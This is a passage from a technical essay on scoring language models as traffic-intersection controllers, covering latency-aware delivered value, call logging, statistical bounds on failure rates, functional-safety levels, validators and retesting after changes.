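Barazandeh and colleagues then compared four models from Anthropic in six configurations on 480 new decisions of the same kind, with equal numbers of easy, intermediate and hard decisions. The table shows the gain per decision for each configuration. A program that calculated p exactly would have gained 0.476 per decision.

| Configuration | By 2.1 s | By 4 s | By 10 s | By 60 s | Cost per 1,000 calls |
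|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, direct | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | $0.26 |
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5, direct | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 | $5.23 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 | $18.51 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning, faster service | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 | $38.14 |
| Fable 5.1, reasoning | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 | $52.02 |

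Sonnet was best at 2.1 seconds, and Opus with the faster service was best from 4 seconds. Opus at ordinary speed ranked last at 2.1 seconds and second at 10 seconds. A test of answer quality alone would have favoured Opus, which chose correctly in 88% of the hard cases at ordinary speed, compared with 17% for Sonnet. But Opus took a median of 7.8 seconds on those cases and 2.8 seconds on the easy ones. By 2.1 seconds, no configuration had gained more than 0.044 per hard decision, whereas the exact program would have gained 0.422.

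Hard cases made up a third of this test but only 2.5% of the decisions that the simulation normally produces. The researchers therefore also weighted the results by how common each type of case was. Sonnet still had the best score at 2.1 seconds, 0.224.

The same approach can include cost. If accepting a good sample is worth V dollars and accepting a bad one loses V, a configuration's net value per decision is V times its delivered gain, minus the cost of the call. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet is worth its extra cost over Haiku's direct answers once V exceeds about 2.7 cents. For an intersection, the cost of a call would hardly matter compared with the harm from a bad decision.

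Separate averages caused more error in predicting a model's value than in choosing a model. For each of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, Barazandeh and colleagues used both methods to choose a configuration on half of the decisions, then scored the choices on the other half. The net values differed in only four combinations, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The prediction error also varied between models. For Haiku with reasoning, the separate averages predicted 0.074 too much at 2.1 seconds, and about half of this error came from mixing decisions of different difficulty. For Fable they predicted slightly too little, and the error almost disappeared when the researchers compared decisions of equal difficulty.

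A test with recorded answers can be misleading if the model answers differently when run again. One arrangement called Haiku and Opus at the same time and used Opus's answer if it arrived on time, or Haiku's direct answer if it didn't. Based on recordings of separate calls, this should have delivered 0.141 by 2.1 seconds, but it delivered 0.085 when run live. Haiku had changed its answer on 23 of the 240 decisions. Run-to-run determinism therefore matters for the score as well as for debugging, though most scores don't account for it.

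The study is a better guide to scoring than to choosing a model for an intersection. Its samples were synthetic, all the hosted models came from one provider, and each test covered a single decision that did not affect later ones. The replays also used answers to a prompt that allowed 60 seconds and so did not call for quick answers. When the prompt stated the real deadline, the delivered gain changed by at most about 0.02, but the intervals include changes of nearly 0.05. An exact program can solve these tasks perfectly, so the results are not a reason to use a language model for them.

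### A record for each call

A tester can compute delivered value only if the log keeps each answer together with its arrival time and the action that ran. For the intersection, each record should contain:

- the state, the model version, the prompt, and a label that links repeats and equivalent states
- the times of observation, sending and receipt, and the latency budget
- the first raw output and the result of each format and safety check
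- the decision, if the parser could read one, even if it came too late
- the fallback for that state, the action that ran, and when it took effect
- the value of the model's decision, of the fallback and of the executed action

Late answers have to stay in the log because v_late can't be calculated without them. The value of the executed action should reflect the traffic when the action took effect, so that a stale answer doesn't count as correct.

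The label for repeats is needed because scoring the value of each call separately can miss inconsistency. When two answers tie, both have full value, so a model that switches between them still gets a perfect score on every call. Consistency therefore needs its own minimum requirement.

The tester also has to assign each outcome a score. In the invented log below, roles that follow the written precedence rules score 1. Roles that are safe but make the wrong vehicle wait score 0, and assigning CLEAR to two conflicting vehicles scores −5. The latency budget is 5 seconds, and the fallback keeps the previous roles.

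| Call | Received after | Model's answer | Value of answer | Value of fallback | What ran | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 s | Correct, same as the previous roles | 1 | 1 | Answer | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 s | Correct, lets a bus go first | 1 | 0 | Answer | 1 |
| 3 | 6.2 s | Correct, lets a new ambulance through | 1 | 0 | Fallback | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 s | Unreadable because of a code fence | None | 1 | Fallback | 1 |
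| 5 | 1.6 s | CLEAR for two conflicting cars | −5 | 0 | Answer | −5 |

Four of the five answers are readable, four are on time, and three of the four readable ones are correct. If an unreadable answer also counts as a failure for logic and role safety, LIDSA's stated formula gives this model 58%, slightly above Kimi K2's score. But the average delivered value over these five calls is −0.4, worse than the 0.4 the intersection would have averaged with the fallback alone.

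That verdict depends on scoring −5 for sending two cars into conflict. If the score were −1, the model and the fallback would tie. Delivered value still requires a judgement about how bad a possible collision is compared with a delayed bus, but that is easier to discuss than whether latency deserves a weight of 40% or 20%.

Testers can also use the same log to estimate the effect of changing the system around the model. If a validator rejected any set of roles that gives CLEAR to conflicting vehicles, the fallback would run instead in call 5. The average delivered value would rise to 0.6, which is 0.2 higher than with the fallback alone.

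Multiplying separate averages would still have overstated this gain. Calls 1 to 3 now have valid answers, with gains of 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67 on average. Two of the five calls gave a valid answer on time, so the predicted gain is 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27. This is too high because the average includes call 3, whose answer would have helped the ambulance but arrived late.

Finally, suppose the fallback is a program that applies the written rules, and the rules cover all five states. With the validator still in place, every call has a value of 1, and the model's gain over the fallback is zero.

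## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Delivered value, like the other scores, is an average over the calls in a test. A small test can miss failures that matter on the road. In LIDSA's benchmark, four of the five models returned readable JSON on all 67 calls, but any of them might fail on the next call. Even if no call fails, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the test can show.

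### The bound after a clean test

If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that n calls all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 10% of calls would get through a test of 67 calls without a failure only about once in 1,200 tests, so a test with no failures practically rules out a failure rate that high. A model that fails on 1% of calls would pass the same test about half the time.

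By convention, a tester excludes every failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without failure | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 67 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
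| 450 | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each of the four models could therefore still return unreadable output on up to 4.4% of calls, nearly as often as Kimi K2 did in the benchmark. A model that gave the same answer all ten times in the determinism scenario could give a different answer on up to 26% of runs. LIDSA's traffic simulation provides better evidence about the format's reliability, because it made roughly 450 calls and none failed.

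Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. The tester also has to report every attempt at the test, because a model with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test once, but an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Even a good model can fail the test, since one with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

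### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeats of one scenario aren't independent evidence about other scenarios. At temperature zero, a model that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so on every repeat. If every repeat gave the same result as the first, LIDSA's 67 calls would count as only 20 trials, and the bound would rise from 4.4% to 13.9%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the formula also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real traffic, and Lakas and colleagues wrote theirs to test particular rules.

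A report has to state whether its parse rate is an average over scenarios or over calls. Kimi K2's rate of 95.0% is probably an average over the 20 scenarios, not the 67 calls. If so, its unreadable answers add up to one lost scenario, which can happen in only two ways. Either three answers were unreadable among the scenarios that ran three times, or all ten were unreadable in the determinism scenario. In the first case 95.5% of calls were readable, and in the second 85.1%. At 120 calls an hour, those rates would mean about 5 and about 18 unreadable answers an hour.

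### Scenarios or repeats

Suppose a test has S scenarios with m repeats of each. Let σ_b² be the variance of the failure rate between scenarios and σ_w² the average variance between repeats of the same scenario. The variance of the measured average is then

σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × m)

For a fixed total of N = S × m calls, with m calls for each of S states, the variance of the estimated failure rate is (m × σ_b² + σ_w²) / N, which is smallest when m = 1. A tester who wants to estimate how often a model fails in traffic should therefore send as many different states as possible, once each.

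Repeats make more sense if scenarios are expensive. If preparing a scenario costs c_s and a call costs c_r, the best number of repeats is

m = √((c_s / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²))

Suppose an expert has to work out the right answer for each scenario, and this costs as much as 100 model calls. If the variance within scenarios (σ_w²) is a quarter of the variance between them (σ_b²), running each scenario five times is best. New scenarios for the intersection cost almost nothing, because a simulator can generate the states and a short program can apply the written rules.

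Measuring run-to-run determinism still requires repeats, and rare situations need their own trials. A tester with 4,000 calls could divide them like this:

- 3,000 different states from simulated traffic, one call each. If none fails, the bound for ordinary traffic is 0.1%. The states should come from many separate runs, because two states a second apart are nearly the same.
- 500 different states in which an ambulance conflicts with a jammed approach, one call each. If these made up 1% of ordinary traffic, the first group would contain only about 30 of them, which gives a bound of 9.5%. With 500, it is 0.6%.
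- Ten near ties, 50 calls each. If all 50 answers to a tie match, the rate of different answers for that tie is at most 5.8%.

### Latency percentiles

LIDSA's 95th-percentile latencies are rough estimates because they depend mostly on the four or so slowest calls out of 67. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a published 95th percentile of 2.54 seconds, and two of its calls took over 5 seconds. With two such calls in 67, the upper bound on the rate of calls over 5 seconds is 9.1%. Because that bound is above 5%, the model's true 95th percentile could be more than 5 seconds, about twice the published figure. GPT-4o's could also be more than 5 seconds, since it had one such call and a bound of 6.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had none, so its true 95th percentile is below 5 seconds at 95% confidence.

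The slowest of 59 calls is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of response time, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, bounding the 99th percentile requires 299 calls, and bounding the 99.9th requires 2,995.

These numbers again assume independent calls, but slow calls tend to cluster when a server is busy. Three thousand calls in one quiet night give little information about response times during the evening rush. The calls should cover many hours and days, and the busiest hours need a separate bound.

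### From calls to hours

If a system makes K calls an hour and each fails with probability p, it has K × p failures an hour on average. At 120 calls an hour, one failure in 1,000 calls means 0.12 an hour, or one about every eight hours. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is about

1 − e^(−K × p × t)

which is 62% over an eight-hour shift and 94% over a day. In medium traffic LIDSA makes only about 19 calls an hour, so the same model would fail about every 53 hours, but the program would then reuse the bad roles until its table was cleared.

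Functional-safety standards limit failure rates. The main general standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Its hourly limits are for systems that act continuously or often. They apply only to dangerous failures, so an unreadable answer doesn't count if the fallback handles it safely. The table below takes the limits from the certification company Intertek (2026) and converts them for a system making 120 calls an hour.

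| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Dangerous failures per call, below | Clean calls needed | Time at one intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 360 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 billion | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 36 billion | 34,000 years |

If every failure were dangerous, a model that fails once in 1,000 calls would exceed the SIL 1 limit by a factor of 12,000. SIL 1 is itself not very strict for a system in wide use, because a thousand intersections that just met it would together have about 88 dangerous failures a year.

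According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an operator can't claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for a control system that isn't designed as a safety system. The lowest rate anyone can claim for a high-integrity system is 10⁻⁹.

These units are easy to mix up. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without stating a unit, but that figure matches neither of the standard's SIL 4 limits. The second limit, for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, is fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

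### Why testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

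Fixing each bug found and extrapolating the improvement does not necessarily save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which six stages of debugging cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

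Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. By the same rule, if all 67 calls in the LIDSA benchmark succeed, there is an even chance that the next 67 will too, which is about 34 minutes of operation at 120 calls an hour. After 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can give the system an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they believed before the test that it was close to that reliable.

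They also explain why engineers can't make up for missing tests as they would with a bridge. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39, so one test at a heavy load covers all lighter loads. Software and language models lack this continuity, so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a similar one.

The argument about time is weaker for a language model than for the flight controls Butler and Finelli had in mind, which process ten or more inputs a second. An intersection needs an answer only every 30 seconds, and a tester can send thousands of requests in parallel. In laboratory tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.26 per 1,000 calls. At that price, the 36 million calls for SIL 1 would cost about $9,000. LIDSA's longer prompts would cost more, but the total would still be small for a safety system. The calls for SIL 4 would cost at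 least $9 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct. If the judging program ignored left turns, as LIDSA's published signature appears to, it would accept the same dangerous roles every time, and another billion trials wouldn't reveal the mistake. The simulated traffic also has to match real traffic to a precision that nobody can check at these rates. For an intersection, these problems seem more serious than the number of calls, at least up to SIL 1.

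*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argues that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

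### Independent safeguards

One reply is that the model can be less reliable if something else catches its mistakes. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 calls and a validator misses one dangerous answer in 10,000. If their failures are independent, then at 120 calls an hour dangerous answers get through at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is slightly too high for SIL 1.

A miss rate of one in 10,000 is the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Without a robust justification, ONR allows a claim of only about three failures in ten demands, which at the intersection would let a dangerous answer through every 28 hours. For a human operator, HSE typically assumes that one response in ten fails, or at best one in 100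 with exceptional care over alarms and training.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the model and the validator don't tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose 1% of states are hard, and in those states each fails independently 10% of the time, while in all other states neither fails. Each then has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million calls, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

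Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nonetheless find clear evidence that using different versions gives some increase in reliability over a single version.

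The assumption of independence is also hard to test. If two programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of joint operation will probably show no joint failure, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that they are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three voting programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. They calculate about 10⁻⁸ system failures an hour if the failures are independent. If they aren't, the rate could be as high as 10⁻².

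Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report recent evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so if one checks another, their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. A short rule-based validator is a better safeguard because it differs more from the model. But the validator and the model read the same state, so both fail if a car announces "straight on" and then turns left. ONR asks for more separation where several different systems must protect against the most serious nuclear hazards. If one is computer-based, another should work without a computer.

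### Operating experience and proofs

Another reply is that operating experience can supply the hours. A thousand intersections together accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 in less than two weeks. To avoid experimenting on the public, the operator can first run the model in parallel with the existing controller, recording the model's decisions without using them. Counting these hours as evidence assumes that the recorded traffic resembles the traffic the model would produce if it controlled the signals, that the log captures every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout.

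Field failures also cluster, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's test cars in California left autonomous mode. When they treated the events as independent, the rate appeared to be falling slightly. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after correcting for this, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

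Experience with other products is even weaker evidence. If a developer's method has produced ten highly reliable systems in ten attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2), gives a 92% chance that the next one will be highly reliable too. That is far from the certainty that a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ requires, and the estimate holds only if the new system resembles the old ones.

Formal checks can verify the software around the model without statistics. Each approach at the intersection is either empty or has a leading car with one of three manoeuvres and one of three roles, which makes ten possibilities per approach and 10⁴ = 10,000 for the whole intersection. A tester can run all of them through the validator and confirm that it never accepts CLEAR for two conflicting cars. The model can't be tested this way because its prompt contains distances, waits and text in far too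 many combinations.

Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof can contain an error, and that it applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real one. At the intersection, the check assumes that the list of conflicting paths is right, that the cars do what they announce, and that the program on the road is the one the tester checked. The check also covers only collisions, not whether the right vehicle goes first.

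### Testing again after a change

This evidence applies only to the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same caution to repairs, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A tester who finds one failure in 3,000 calls and corrects the prompt therefore can't count the 2,999 successes as evidence about the new prompt.

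How much to repeat depends on the change:

- **Parser or schema check.** The tester can run the new parser on the raw answers in the log, without calling the model again. If the schema in the prompt also changes, this counts as a prompt change.
- **Server hardware, software or load.** Latency needs a new test under the new conditions. Decisions may change too, because the order of addition can change, so the tester should repeat the near ties first and then a fresh random sample.
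- **Prompt or model.** Everything needs a new test, including latency, since a new model may write longer answers.

Comparing the old and new versions doesn't reduce the number of calls. To show that their decisions differ in fewer than one state in 1,000, the tester again needs about 3,000 different states in which they agree. A comparison is still useful when experts would otherwise have to judge every answer, because they need to review only the disagreements. The tester should use states that weren't in the old test, especially if engineers adjusted the prompt until it passed that test.

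Frequent updates therefore limit what operators can learn from operating experience. A single intersection would need 34 years without a dangerous failure to support a SIL 1 claim, and a hosted model is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long. An operator with 1,000 intersections could collect the same evidence between two updates, but only if all the intersections run the same model version and the provider announces every change.
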